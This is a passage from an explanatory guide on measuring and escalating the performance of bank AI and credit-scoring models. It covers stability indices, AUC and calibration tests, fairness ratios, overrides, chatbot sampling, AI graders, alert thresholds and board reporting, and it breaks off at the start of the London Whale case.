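Here *e* is a band's share at design, *a* is its share now and ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. A rise in one band therefore cannot cancel a fall in another.

Suppose that five bands each held 20% of applicants at design and now hold 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%.

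| Band | Share at design | Share now | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest scores) | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.011 |
| 5 (highest scores) | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.135 |

By custom, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. With an index of 0.135, staff should find out why the applicants have changed. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in E. M. Lewis's 1994 textbook on credit scoring and calls them arbitrary.

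The index does not show whether applicants have become safer or riskier. Suppose the default rates in the five bands, from the lowest scores to the highest, are 12, 6, 4, 2 and 1%. The average default rate was 5% at design and is 3.7% with the new shares, so applicants have become safer. If the shares had moved the other way, with 30% of applicants in the lowest band and 10% in the highest, the average would be 6.3%, but the index would still be 0.135.

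The customary marks also take no account of how many applicants the lender has counted. Even if nothing has changed, two random samples will differ a little. With *B* bands and samples of *n* and *m* people, chance alone gives an average index of roughly

(*B* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

With ten bands and two samples of 200 people, the index averages 9 × 0.01, or 0.09, when nothing has changed. About a third of such comparisons would exceed 0.1, and staff would investigate a change that never happened. With 20,000 people in each sample, the average is only 0.0009. An index of 0.09 would then be overwhelming evidence of a real change, although by convention a value below 0.1 needs no action.

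Potgieter and colleagues tested the marks on a million simulated datasets for each of several settings. With ten bands, 50 recent applicants and no real change, the index reached 0.25 about 24% of the time, which would have led to a sound model being rebuilt. With 100 applicants, this happened less than 1% of the time. When they simulated a real change with a true index of 0.1, the index almost never reached 0.25 in samples of 500. That is arguably the right result, because 0.1 is only at the bottom of the range for investigation, though they count it as a failure to notice drift. The false alarms in small samples are a better reason to distrust the marks.

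A standard significance test allows for sample size, but in large samples it can flag trivial changes. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender whose customers go from 50% male to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the test finds the change significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, even though it is too small to justify rebuilding a model.

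Potgieter and colleagues address both faults by having the lender first decide how much change it will tolerate. Their statistic adds up (*a* − *e*)²/*e* over the bands, which comes to 0.125 in the five-band example. If the lender tolerates two percentage points of change in each band, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and has 1,000 recent applicants, the limit is about 0.024, so the applicants have clearly changed by more than the lender tolerates. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, but a manager can judge whether two percentage points per band is reasonable, which few could do for a cutoff of 0.25.

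For a board report, the overlap measure that du Pisanie and colleagues recommend is simpler still. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band, here 10 + 15 + 20 + 20 + 20, or 85%. The other 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the original pattern.

Lenders should check each input as well as the final score, because changes in two inputs can offset each other. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, fewer applicants had made recent credit enquiries, which lowered risk, but more had a credit card with another provider, which raised it. The average default rate barely moved, from 9.92% to 9.69%. The index was only 0.019 for the groups of predicted risk, but 0.205 for the credit-card input. A lender that looked only at the scores would have missed both changes, and the average would move if one of them later reversed.

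Small changes can also add up. In another of their simulations, six of the ten inputs shifted by five percentage points each, and the average default rate rose to 10.67%, or about 75 more defaults among 10,000 customers. The index for each of those inputs stayed below 0.025. In the same simulation, the index for outstanding balances was infinite even though their distribution had not changed. This happened because a band for very large balances was empty in the original data and held a few people in the new data. Staff can avoid this by merging very small bands.

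A high index may not mean that the model is wrong. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit record for its advertising. Everyone then has one more enquiry on file, so a model that counts enquiries as a sign of risk gives them all worse scores, although nobody has become riskier. The model can also be wrong when the index is low, because the same kinds of applicants may now default more often.

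The choice of baseline matters too, especially for a model that keeps learning. If staff compare each month only with the one before, a long series of small changes will never cause concern. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to monitor how automatic updates affect such a model's output, and to notice when minor changes have together become material. The easiest way to notice this is to compare every month with the original data.

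### Does the tool still rank cases correctly?

A credit model is useful mainly because it gives risky applicants worse scores than safe ones. Once some borrowers have defaulted, staff can check whether it still does. The usual measure is the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". Staff can calculate it without drawing a curve, by pairing every borrower who defaulted with every borrower who repaid. A pair counts as 1 if the defaulter had the worse score, ½ if the scores were equal and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average across all pairs.

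Suppose three borrowers with scores of 480, 500 and 700 defaulted, and four with scores of 550, 600, 650 and 720 repaid. Matching each borrower who defaulted with each who repaid makes 12 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the borrower who defaulted had the lower score. The borrowers with 480 and 500 scored below all four who repaid, and the one with 700 scored below only one, so the AUC is (4 + 4 + 1)/12, or 0.75. A model that scored people at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

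The *Gini coefficient*, also called the accuracy ratio, is 2 × AUC − 1, which is 0.5 here. It contains the same information as AUC on a different scale, so a healthy AUC and a healthy Gini in the same report count as one piece of evidence.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers at or below that score. In the example, the gap is widest at 500, where two of the three defaulters and none of the repayers score at or below that level, so the statistic is 67 percentage points. Because it describes the model at only one score, a wide gap at 500 has little to do with the decisions of a lender whose cut-off is 620.

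*Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* favours the AUC and the accuracy ratio because statisticians have studied their properties well. This helps when the AUC falls and staff need to know whether chance could explain it. The ECB's test divides the fall by *s*, the estimated standard deviation of the current AUC:

*S* = (AUC at development − AUC now) / *s*

If a model's AUC has dropped from 0.78 to 0.74 and the lender has 100 defaults among 5,000 loans, *s* is typically about 0.029 and *S* is about 1.4. A sound model would show a drop at least that large about one time in twelve. If the lender has 1,000 defaults among 50,000 loans, the same drop gives an *s* of about 0.009 and an *S* above 4, so the model has almost certainly got worse. The number of defaults matters far more than the number of loans. The ECB's instructions allow banks with few defaults to pool three years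 of data.

A lender can also lower its model's AUC by changing its lending policy. If it stops lending to the riskiest fifth of applicants, the remaining borrowers are more alike and harder to rank, so the AUC falls even though the model hasn't changed. For the same reason, a vendor's AUC for all applicants isn't comparable with the lender's AUC for the borrowers it accepted.

### Are its probabilities right?

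The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model estimates every borrower's chance of default at half the correct figure, its AUC is the same as if the estimates were right, but the lender will charge too little interest and hold too little capital. Staff therefore also compare the predicted number of defaults with the actual number, a check known as *calibration*.

For example, a lender has 5,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2%. It expects 100 defaults and gets 130. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

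√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9.

The extra 30 defaults are about three standard deviations, and a correct model would produce 130 or more only about once in 500 years. The ECB's instructions use a similar calculation, the Jeffreys test. For *D* defaults among *N* borrowers, it calculates how much of a beta distribution with parameters *D* + ½ and *N* − *D* + ½ lies below the predicted rate. Here that share is about 0.2%, which again suggests that the prediction was too low.

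Borrowers do not default independently, however. They lose their jobs in the same recession and pay the same higher interest rates. Tasche, in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, considers the standard test unreliable for this reason. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults, the variance of the total is multiplied by

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*.

With 5,000 loans, a correlation of only 0.001 between defaults multiplies the variance by six and raises the standard deviation from 9.9 to about 24. The extra 30 defaults are then about 1.2 standard deviations above the expected number, and an excess at least that large would occur roughly one year in ten even with a good model.

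*Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* points out that allowing for correlation makes the test weaker. A lender that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm will question the model at about 117 defaults if it assumes defaults are independent. If it allows for the small correlation, it will wait for about 140, and the model will pass in most years even if the true default rate is 2.6%. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, proposes a more general correction to the standard test and checks banks' models against data from 2017 to 2024.

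A manager who sees 130 defaults should therefore find out what caused the excess, and whether that cause will last, before blaming the model or bad luck. If defaults rose by a similar amount at other lenders, the economy is the likelier cause. If they rose only among customers from one price-comparison website, the model probably misjudges those customers. Several years of defaults above the prediction would also count against the model, even if no single year would on its own.

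The total number of defaults can match the prediction even when the model no longer separates safe borrowers from risky ones. Suppose half of the 5,000 loans have a predicted default rate of 1% and the other half 3%. The lender expects 25 defaults in the first group and 75 in the second, but gets 50 in each. The total is the expected 100, but both groups defaulted at the same 2% rate. The ECB has banks run the Jeffreys test on every grade as well as on the whole portfolio, which would catch this. More tests also produce more false alarms. If a bank tests ten grades independently, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 40% chance of at least one.

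The ECB uses the Jeffreys test to check only whether default predictions are too low, because those leave a bank with too little capital. A model that overstates risk will pass, even though it makes loans more expensive and leads the lender to reject people who would have repaid. A lender that cares about its customers or its sales should therefore check for errors in both directions.

### Is it fair?

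The simplest way to measure fairness is to compare groups' approval rates. In the earlier loan example, the model approved 50% of self-employed applicants and 83% of everyone else. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 0.6. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign in hiring, and some lenders borrow that figure. The 0.8 threshold is a convention, like the marks for the stability index.

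A gap in approval rates may reflect a real difference in risk, so staff should also compare error rates. In the example, the self-employed were no riskier than the others, yet the model refused creditworthy self-employed applicants about three times as often as other creditworthy applicants. Among approved borrowers, 2% of the self-employed defaulted (100 of 5,000), compared with 2.5% of the others (1,900 of 75,000). The lower default rate suggests that the lender held the self-employed to a stricter standard, but doesn't prove it, because an average doesn't show how borrowers close to the cut-off behaved.

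If two groups default at different rates, the measurements will usually conflict, because a model's probabilities can be correct for both groups while the lender wrongly refuses a larger share of one. Suppose a model sorts applicants into a safe band, with a predicted default rate of 2%, and a risky band, with a predicted rate of 20%, and both predictions are exactly right for each group. The risky band contains 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the lender refuses everyone in it. It therefore refuses about 8% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, and about 35% of those in group B.

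The lender could narrow that gap by using a different cut-off for each group, which may be unlawful, or by finding better information about the people in the risky band, most of whom would repay. No formula can determine which kind of equality matters most. Senior management should choose one before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick whichever measurement looks best.

Small groups make all these comparisons uncertain. With 100 applicants, an approval rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A lender that doesn't record a characteristic such as race must estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses, and mistakes in those estimates can hide a real gap.

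### Do staff trust it?

The override rate is the share of cases in which staff replaced the model's result. If loan officers change 400 of 5,000 ratings, the rate is 8%. The ECB's instructions require banks to report the number of customers with overrides but set no pass mark. The right level is hard to determine, because a rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that the officers approve its results without checking them.

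A high override rate is easier to interpret. In its 2026 guide, the ECB expects banks to treat excessive overrides, or a build-up of poorly justified ones, as a strong sign that a machine-learning model's design may be flawed, particularly in its complexity. Officers who constantly override a model may know something about borrowers that the model does not use. They may also not understand the model, which is itself a problem.

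The direction and source of overrides are more informative than their total number. If 380 of 400 overrides raise the borrower's rating, the officers may be trying to get loans approved. If half of the overrides come from one branch, the manager should visit that branch before rebuilding the model.

Staff can also influence a result without appearing to overrule it, by changing what they enter into the model. An officer who thinks an applicant's income will soon rise might enter the higher figure, and the model will then approve the loan. The ECB calls this an input override and expects banks to monitor it separately from changes to the final rating. It also wants banks to measure, where possible, what human judgement adds to the model's performance. A bank can calculate the AUC twice, once with the model's original ratings and once with the ratings after overrides. If the first AUC is higher,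 the officers are making the ranking worse.

### Waiting for outcomes

A lender can calculate the AUC and run the calibration tests only once it knows who defaulted. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender accepts 100 customers with an average chance of default of 5% over the next twelve months. It must wait until the twelve months are over to check whether about five of them defaulted. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year will have made 20,000 with the same model by the time the first day's borrowers complete their year.

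The delay is longer for an annual report. Loans made in December 2026 do not complete their first year until December 2027, so a full review of the model's 2026 decisions cannot appear before 2028. By then the lender may have changed its products, its prices or the model.

The Federal Reserve distinguishes between outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. Ongoing monitoring also covers changes in products, customers and markets, and it can start on the day of launch. The table shows when different kinds of evidence become available for a loan made in January. Payments are monthly from February, and a default is defined as three missed payments.

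| Evidence | Earliest date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index, approval rates, overrides | January | Contains nothing about repayment |
| First missed payment | February | Many people who miss one payment catch up |
| First defaults | April | Most defaults come later |
| Complete one-year default rate | The following January | The lender has made a year of further loans |
| Final loss after recoveries | Often years later | Too late for most decisions about the model |

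Early missed payments are probably the best substitute for defaults, provided that the lender compares loans of the same age. Suppose that 1.5% of older loans had a missed payment within three months and 5% defaulted within a year. Of the 1,667 loans the lender made this January, 40 (2.4%) have a missed payment by April, compared with the 25 expected from the older loans' rate. If the ratio of early missed payments to defaults holds, about 8% of the new loans will default within a year. The lender has this estimate nine months before the one-year results.

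The ratio may not hold. A failed direct-debit run, for example, could make hundreds of customers miss a payment on the same day through no fault of their own. The ECB has banks count such "technical defaults" separately, and doing the same for early missed payments would help. A payment holiday, by contrast, makes struggling borrowers look healthy for a few months. Because of these distortions, early signs justify looking at loan files but only weakly support rebuilding a model.

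Banks that regrade existing borrowers can also track how those borrowers move between grades. One ECB measure adds up the number of grades by which borrowers fell and divides it by the total if each of them had moved as far as possible. Suppose a bank has ten grades, with grade 1 the safest, and 120 borrowers fall from grade 4, 100 of them by one grade and 20 by three. Together they fall 160 grades. Each could move at most six grades, so the maximum is 720 and the measure is 0.22. It would also be 0.22 if 1,200 borrowers fell in the same proportions, because it measures the size of the typical fall. Managers therefore also need to know how many borrowers fell.

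Other tools can be checked sooner. A trading firm can compare an algorithm's orders with its instructions within seconds, and cardholders usually report fraud within days or weeks. But a bank has better evidence of the fraud its filter misses than of the honest payments it blocks, because victims of fraud complain, while a blocked customer may just use another bank's card. To count the payments it wrongly blocked, the bank has to contact a sample of blocked customers.

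### Generative AI: sampled answers and source documents

Most chatbot answers have no later outcome, such as a loan default, that a bank can check them against. American banks also cannot take their measurements from the Federal Reserve's model guidance, which excludes generative AI.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* summarises a handbook that the Association of Banks in Singapore published in March 2026. The handbook draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI and has banks choose safeguards according to the type of use and its risk. Its two case studies cover extracting and summarising documents, and writing code. Measurements must also vary with the use. Staff can check code by running tests, although the tests may be incomplete. A summary can omit an important fact even when every sentence is accurate, and staff will notice only if they read the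 original.

For a customer-service chatbot, the basic measurement is the error rate in a sample of answers. Reviewers might check 400 answers in a week against the bank's policies and find 12 wrong, or 3%. The true rate could plausibly be between about 1.7% and 5.2%. If they find 20 wrong answers in the next week's sample of 400, the chatbot may have got worse, but chance could easily explain the difference. To detect a rise from 3% to 5% reliably, they would need to check about 1,500 answers in each period.

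A purely random sample also wastes effort on easy questions. Suppose that 2,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers each month are about missed payments. A random sample of 400 would include only about eight of them. The bank could instead review 200 answers about missed payments and 200 about everything else. If it finds 20 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, the error rates are 10% and 2%. The overall rate is

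0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 2% = 2.16%.

Dividing 24 errors by 400 answers would give 6%, which far overstates the chatbot's overall error rate. The overall rate matters less here than the 10%, because a wrong answer about missed payments can lead to a customer losing their home.

Many banks connect their chatbots to a library of approved documents, so reviewers can measure *support*, the share of factual claims in an answer that those documents back up. An answer with five claims, four of which appear in the bank's policy, scores 80%. Checking support is quicker than checking whether an answer is true, and it catches invented policies like the one Air Canada's chatbot produced. But the supporting document may be out of date, and an answer can score 100% while leaving out an exception. For example, "You can withdraw your savings without a penalty" may come straight from a policy whose next sentence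 limits this to accounts more than a year old.

Reviewers can also keep a fixed set of test questions and put them to the chatbot whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. They should compare the answers one by one. Suppose the old version got 10 of 500 questions wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong. The totals are close, but if both versions got only three of the same questions wrong, the new version has fixed seven errors and introduced nine. Staff who knew the old version's weak spots now have to learn new ones. Rewording each question a few times also shows whether customers who describe the same problem differently get the same answer.

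A fixed test set becomes less useful as customers' questions change. The stability index can measure this change if it uses topics instead of score bands. If questions about fraud rise from 5% to 15% of the total, last year's test set no longer represents what customers ask.

### Hand-overs and complaints

Banks also measure how often a chatbot hands a conversation to an employee. Managers like this number to fall because fewer hand-overs save money, but it falls both when the chatbot improves and when customers can't find the button for a human. The share of customers who contact the bank again within a week helps to show which has happened. Suppose that hand-overs drop from 3,000 to 2,000 in 10,000 conversations, while repeat contacts rise from 500 to 1,200. Because 700 more customers came back, the bank may have only delayed much of the work it seemed to save.

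Many banks would want an employee to take over when a customer mentions a bereavement, a scam or trouble paying for food. Reviewers can pick out these conversations and count how many were handed over. The total hand-over rate doesn't show this, because it could be 20% even if half of these customers never reached an employee.

Complaints are easy to count and worth reading, although they miss customers who believed a wrong answer. The bank should at least divide the number of complaints by the number of conversations. If complaints rise from 50 to 80 while conversations rise from 100,000 to 200,000, the complaint rate falls from 5 to 4 per 10,000 conversations.

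### Can one AI grade another?

Human reviewers can read only a tiny share of a busy chatbot's answers, so many firms have a second language model grade them. The grader receives the customer's question, the chatbot's answer, the relevant documents and a list of criteria, and returns a mark. It can grade every answer overnight for much less than reviewers would cost.

The grader also makes mistakes, and they matter most when wrong answers are rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 answers are wrong, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the right answers.

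| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Passed | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

A manager who took the flagged share as the error rate would report 6.5%, more than three times the truth. Only a quarter of the flagged answers are actually wrong. If *f* is the flagged share, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and *w* is the share of right answers that it wrongly flags, staff can correct the estimate:

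error rate = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

To use this formula, the bank needs *c* and *w*, which it can learn only by having people grade some of the same answers. Vendors often quote a single figure instead, the share of answers on which the grader and human reviewers agree. That share is about 95% in this example, but a grader that passed every answer without reading it would agree with perfect reviewers 98% of the time.

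A vendor's update to the grader can also change the figures without anyone at the bank noticing the cause. If the updated grader wrongly flags 7% of right answers, the flagged share rises from 6.5% to about 8.5%, and the chatbot appears to have got worse even though it hasn't changed. Staff can detect this by keeping a few hundred answers that people have already marked and running them through the grader after every update.

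A language model that grades a chatbot built on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, so it may give full marks to an answer that gets a tax rule wrong. Researchers have also found that language models used as graders tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to text that resembles their own. Using a different company's model as the grader probably helps, but the two models may have been trained on much of the same text, and neither will detect that the bank's policy document is out of date.

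An AI grader is still useful for deciding which answers people should read first. In the example, reviewers who read flagged answers find an error in one of every four, compared with one in fifty if they choose at random. They also need to read some of the answers the grader passed, because that is the only way to find the errors it misses. Those 400 errors are spread over 93,500 answers, or about one in 234, so a reviewer who reads 200 at random may well find none. It makes sense to take most of that sample from the topics where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

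## How do monitoring results lead to action?

Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about the faulty server before the market opened, and nobody had the job of reading them. A bank that measures its AI tools every month can fail in the same way if the results go to a shared inbox. For each measurement, the bank has to decide in advance which values require action, who receives the alert, how soon that person must respond and what that person is authorized to do.

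*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, or observing a system against set standards, from intervention, or acting on the findings. People can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have the power to take it. People at several levels can hold that power. A loan officer can correct one decision, developers can retrain a model after weeks of results, and a compliance officer can order the retraining. An analyst who sees a model failing but has to wait for next month's committee has responsibility without power, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of control.

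### One reading, from the loan book to the board

A hypothetical lender makes 80,000 personal loans a year. Its model predicts that 2.5% of borrowers will default within a year, and the board has set a limit of 3%. As an early sign of defaults, the lender counts loans with a missed payment in the first three months. Of its older loans, 0.75% had an early missed payment and 2.5% defaulted. At the same ratio, the board's 3% limit corresponds to early missed payments on 0.9% of loans.

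The lender makes about 6,667 loans a month and expects early missed payments on 50 of them. The board's limit corresponds to 60, but chance alone would push the count that high in about one month in eleven. Over three months, the lender makes 20,000 loans, expects 150 early missed payments and reaches the limit at 180. Chance alone would produce 180 or more only about one time in a hundred. The lender therefore treats 60 in a month as an amber threshold, which requires someone to investigate, and 180 in three months as a red threshold, which requires someone to act.

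In early July, the monitoring software counts 190 early missed payments among the loans made from January to March. It sends a red alert to the head of personal lending, who owns the model, and to the independent risk staff and the responsible executive. The owner has until the next working day to acknowledge the alert and five working days to decide on a response.

Analysts first rule out a failed direct-debit run. They then find that 50 of the missed payments come from the 2,000 loans made through one price-comparison website, where the lender expected 15. The other 18,000 loans have 140 missed payments, close to the expected 135. The owner stops automatic approvals for applicants from that website and sends their applications to underwriters. About 40 arrive each working day, which two underwriters can handle at 20 each.

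The count of 190 implies a default rate of about 3.2%, which is above the board's limit. The executive therefore tells the chair of the board's risk committee that week instead of waiting for the next quarterly meeting.

The lender's full escalation table might look like this. The levels are illustrative, and another lender would need its own.

| | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Early missed payments | 60 of one month's loans | 180 of three months' loans |
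| Stability index for applicants | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fall in AUC since development | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| One group's approval rate divided by another's | Below 0.85 | Below 0.80 |
| Scores that staff override | Above 8% or below 1% | Above 15% |
| Applications scored without an income figure | 1% in a day | 5% in an hour |
| Who receives the alert | Owner | Owner, independent risk staff and responsible executive |
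| Deadline | Explanation within ten working days | Decision within five working days, or one hour for missing income figures |
| Usual response | Check the data, read some loan files, measure again | Restrict, recalibrate or replace the model |
| If the deadline passes | The alert becomes red | The chief risk officer decides and informs the board's risk committee |

The deadline for missing income figures is much shorter because a broken data feed affects every applicant at once and analysts can confirm it without statistics. A very low number of overrides also triggers an amber alert, because the officers may have stopped checking.

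Lenders can find ready-made thresholds, but one that is sensible for a large bank could be useless for a small one because it isn't adjusted for how much data the lender has. RiskTemplate (2026), a supplier of template risk documents, gives a fall of three to five points in the Gini coefficient as a typical trigger for revalidating a model. At a lender with only 100 defaults, the coefficient has a standard deviation of nearly six points, so a sound model would show a three-point fall about 30% of the time. With 1,000 defaults, that would happen about 5% of the time.

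### Choosing the response

The Federal Reserve lets each bank set its own policy for responding to a deteriorating model. The right response depends on what has gone wrong and how quickly it does harm.

Closer monitoring is appropriate when a reading is amber and the cause is unknown. Managers are likely to overuse it because it is easy and commits them to nothing, so the decision needs an end date. For example, the owner could agree to check weekly until October and to restrict lending then if early missed payments are still high.

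Tighter limits let the firm keep using a tool where it still works. The lender in the example excluded one website from automatic approval, and it could also have capped the size of those loans.

Recalibration helps when a model still ranks borrowers correctly but its probabilities are wrong. Suppose defaults are 30% higher than predicted in every grade and the AUC has not changed. Developers can raise all the probabilities by 30%, so that a predicted 4% becomes 5.2%. Until they have tested the change, the bank can apply an *overlay*, which adjusts the model's output without changing the model. If the AUC has fallen, neither step will repair the ranking, and the developers probably have to rebuild the model.

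The Prudential Regulation Authority's draft of Britain's rules on model risk (2022) said that exceptions for a model's use should be temporary and have senior management's support. It also said that firms should set a maximum tolerance for poor performance and respond to breaches with controls such as an alternative model or more frequent monitoring. The regulator made the text on escalation less prescriptive in the final version, according to *PS6/23*, the accompanying policy statement. This gave firms more flexibility, but temporary fixes tend to stay in place, and a firm that sets no end date of its own may still be using a "temporary" overlay years later.

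Few lenders keep enough spare underwriters to assess 400 applications a day by hand, so an older model is often a more realistic fallback than manual work. Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects firms to plan for a model that becomes unavailable, deteriorates or fails. In *Guideline E-23*, OSFI also expects firms to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. The application form may no longer collect a fact that the model needs, so somebody should occasionally run the old model on a recent week's applications.

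When harm is fast or hard to reverse, staff should stop the tool before they look for the cause, which Knight's technicians did not do. The person on duty needs the authority to stop it without asking permission, and should not have to fear punishment for a false alarm. If someone wrongly stops the credit model for an afternoon, about 200 applicants wait an extra day. Restarting can require more people to agree, because a second failure is worse than a longer delay.

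Some tools cannot be switched off safely. Without a fraud filter, a bank would have to either let fraudulent payments through or block every payment, including those from honest customers. It needs a simpler substitute, such as a fixed rule that holds unusually large payments until an employee has called the customer.

If a tool keeps breaching its thresholds, the firm should consider retiring it. OSFI gives repeated breaches and excessive overrides as reasons to do so. A firm could require a formal decision to keep or replace any tool with three red alerts in a year, so that nobody treats each breach as an isolated event.

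### How many false alarms are too many?

A large bank that checks 200 tools every month, using ten measures for each, takes 2,000 measurements a month. If each measurement has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing is wrong, managers get about 20 false alarms a month. At one day's work per alarm, these would occupy one analyst full-time. If four of the 2,000 measurements reflect real faults and the thresholds catch about half of them, staff will see about ten false alarms for every real one and will soon expect each new alarm to be false.

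Stricter thresholds reduce the number of false alarms, but they also let real faults run for longer. The cost of a threshold per measurement per month is roughly

*a* × *C* + *q* × *L*/*d*,

where *a* is the false-alarm rate, *C* is the cost of investigating a false alarm, *q* is the chance that a fault begins in a given month, *L* is the monthly loss from an undetected fault and *d* is the chance of detecting it each month. The average fault lasts 1/*d* months before somebody notices.

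In the table, an investigation costs £1,000, a fault begins in one month out of 200, and each fault shifts the measurement by 2.5 times its normal standard deviation. An undetected fault costs £100,000 a month in a mortgage model and £500 in a tool that forecasts customer calls.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month across the bank | Faults caught in the first month | Average time to detection | Monthly cost per measurement, mortgage model | Monthly cost per measurement, call forecaster |
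|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80% | 1.2 months | £670 | £53 |
| 1% | 20 | 57% | 1.8 months | £890 | £14 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 28% | 3.6 months | £1,800 | £10 |

The bank should accept frequent false alarms from the mortgage model and very few from the call forecaster. A single false-alarm rate of 1% for every tool would suit neither, though it is simple to administer. The best rate also depends on how often tools fail, which few banks know. If faults were ten times rarer, 1% would be slightly better than 5% for the mortgage model.

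A bank can also reduce false alarms without raising every threshold. It can drop one of any two measures that duplicate each other, such as the AUC and the Gini coefficient, and combine alerts that have the same cause, because one broken data feed may affect thirty tools. It can also wait for a second reading. If staff act only when a measurement crosses its 5% threshold two months in a row, the bank gets about five false alarms a month and still catches about 65% of these faults by the second month. This works only if the two readings use different data. Twelve-month averages for May and June share eleven months of data, so a false alarm in May will usually recur in June.

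Before adopting a threshold, analysts should apply it to several years of past results. They can count how often it would have raised an alarm and see whether it would have caught the faults the bank already knows about.

The choice also reflects how much harm the bank will tolerate, so analysts should not make it alone. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), the board's risk appetite should include thresholds for acceptable performance and a tolerance for errors. Each model's owner is accountable for monitoring the model against these limits. The bank's policies should also explain how staff decide between recalibrating and rebuilding a model after a breach, and how they investigate the cause. In October 2025, the regulator met 21 firms to discuss how to apply these principles to AI (PRA, *The PRA holds model risk management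 roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025).

### How often should staff measure?

OSFI ties the frequency of monitoring to a model's risk rating, and the Federal Reserve also mentions the availability of new data. A fault in the mortgage model costs about £3,300 a day. If staff measure monthly and need five days to respond, a fault can run for 35 days and cost about £117,000, even if the first measurement catches it. Measuring weekly would reduce those maximums to 12 days and about £40,000.

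But if the bank measured weekly and kept the same 1% false alarm rate, its false alarms would rise from 20 a month to about 87. Each week also has only about a quarter of a month's data, which roughly doubles the random variation. For the lender in the earlier example, a daily count of early missed payments would be almost entirely noise.

One tool may therefore need several monitoring schedules. Software can check every hour that income figures are arriving, while staff compare the mix of applicants monthly and calculate the AUC quarterly. A quarterly check of everything is probably enough for the call forecaster.

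### What should a board report contain?

Regulators differ on how often the board should hear about models. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, requires quarterly reports to the committee that oversees models and yearly reports to the board. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects "regular" board reports on significant risks, changes in performance and compliance with the firm's own framework. A yearly report is too slow for a serious breach, so urgent cases need a separate route, such as a call to the risk committee's chair.

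For the bank with 200 tools, a useful summary could fit on one page:

| | This quarter | Last quarter | A year ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools in use | 200 | 188 | 140 |
| Material tools with an open red breach | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Oldest open red breach | 140 days | 50 days | 12 days |
| Thresholds loosened after a breach | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit scores that staff overrode | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Incidents that harmed customers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
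| Tools without an owner | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tools with no performance measurement | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The line on incidents suggests that things are improving, but the other lines are worrying. The oldest breach was already open at the last meeting and nobody has fixed it. Managers have loosened four thresholds after breaches, and the share of tools that nobody measures has risen from about 9% to 20%. A director should ask why overrides have fallen.

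The age of the oldest open breach is more useful than the average time taken to close breaches. The average excludes breaches that are still open, so it leaves out one that has been open for 140 days.

Monitoring reports also need a separate line for unmeasured tools. Suppose 150 of a bank's 200 tools are within their thresholds, 10 are in breach and staff have not measured the other 40. The report's writer can truthfully state that 94% of measured tools are performing as expected, but the bank knows this about only 75% of all its tools.

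Each material breach reported to the board should come with a proposed decision, such as paying for a new model, accepting the risk until a stated date or withdrawing the tool. If the report only marks the breach red and "under review", directors have nothing to decide, and the breach will probably still be open next quarter.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built up the positions in London. They were so large that other traders nicknamed the person behind them the London Whale. The case is relevant here, even though the risk model was not AI, because managers had plenty of measurements and did not act on them properly.

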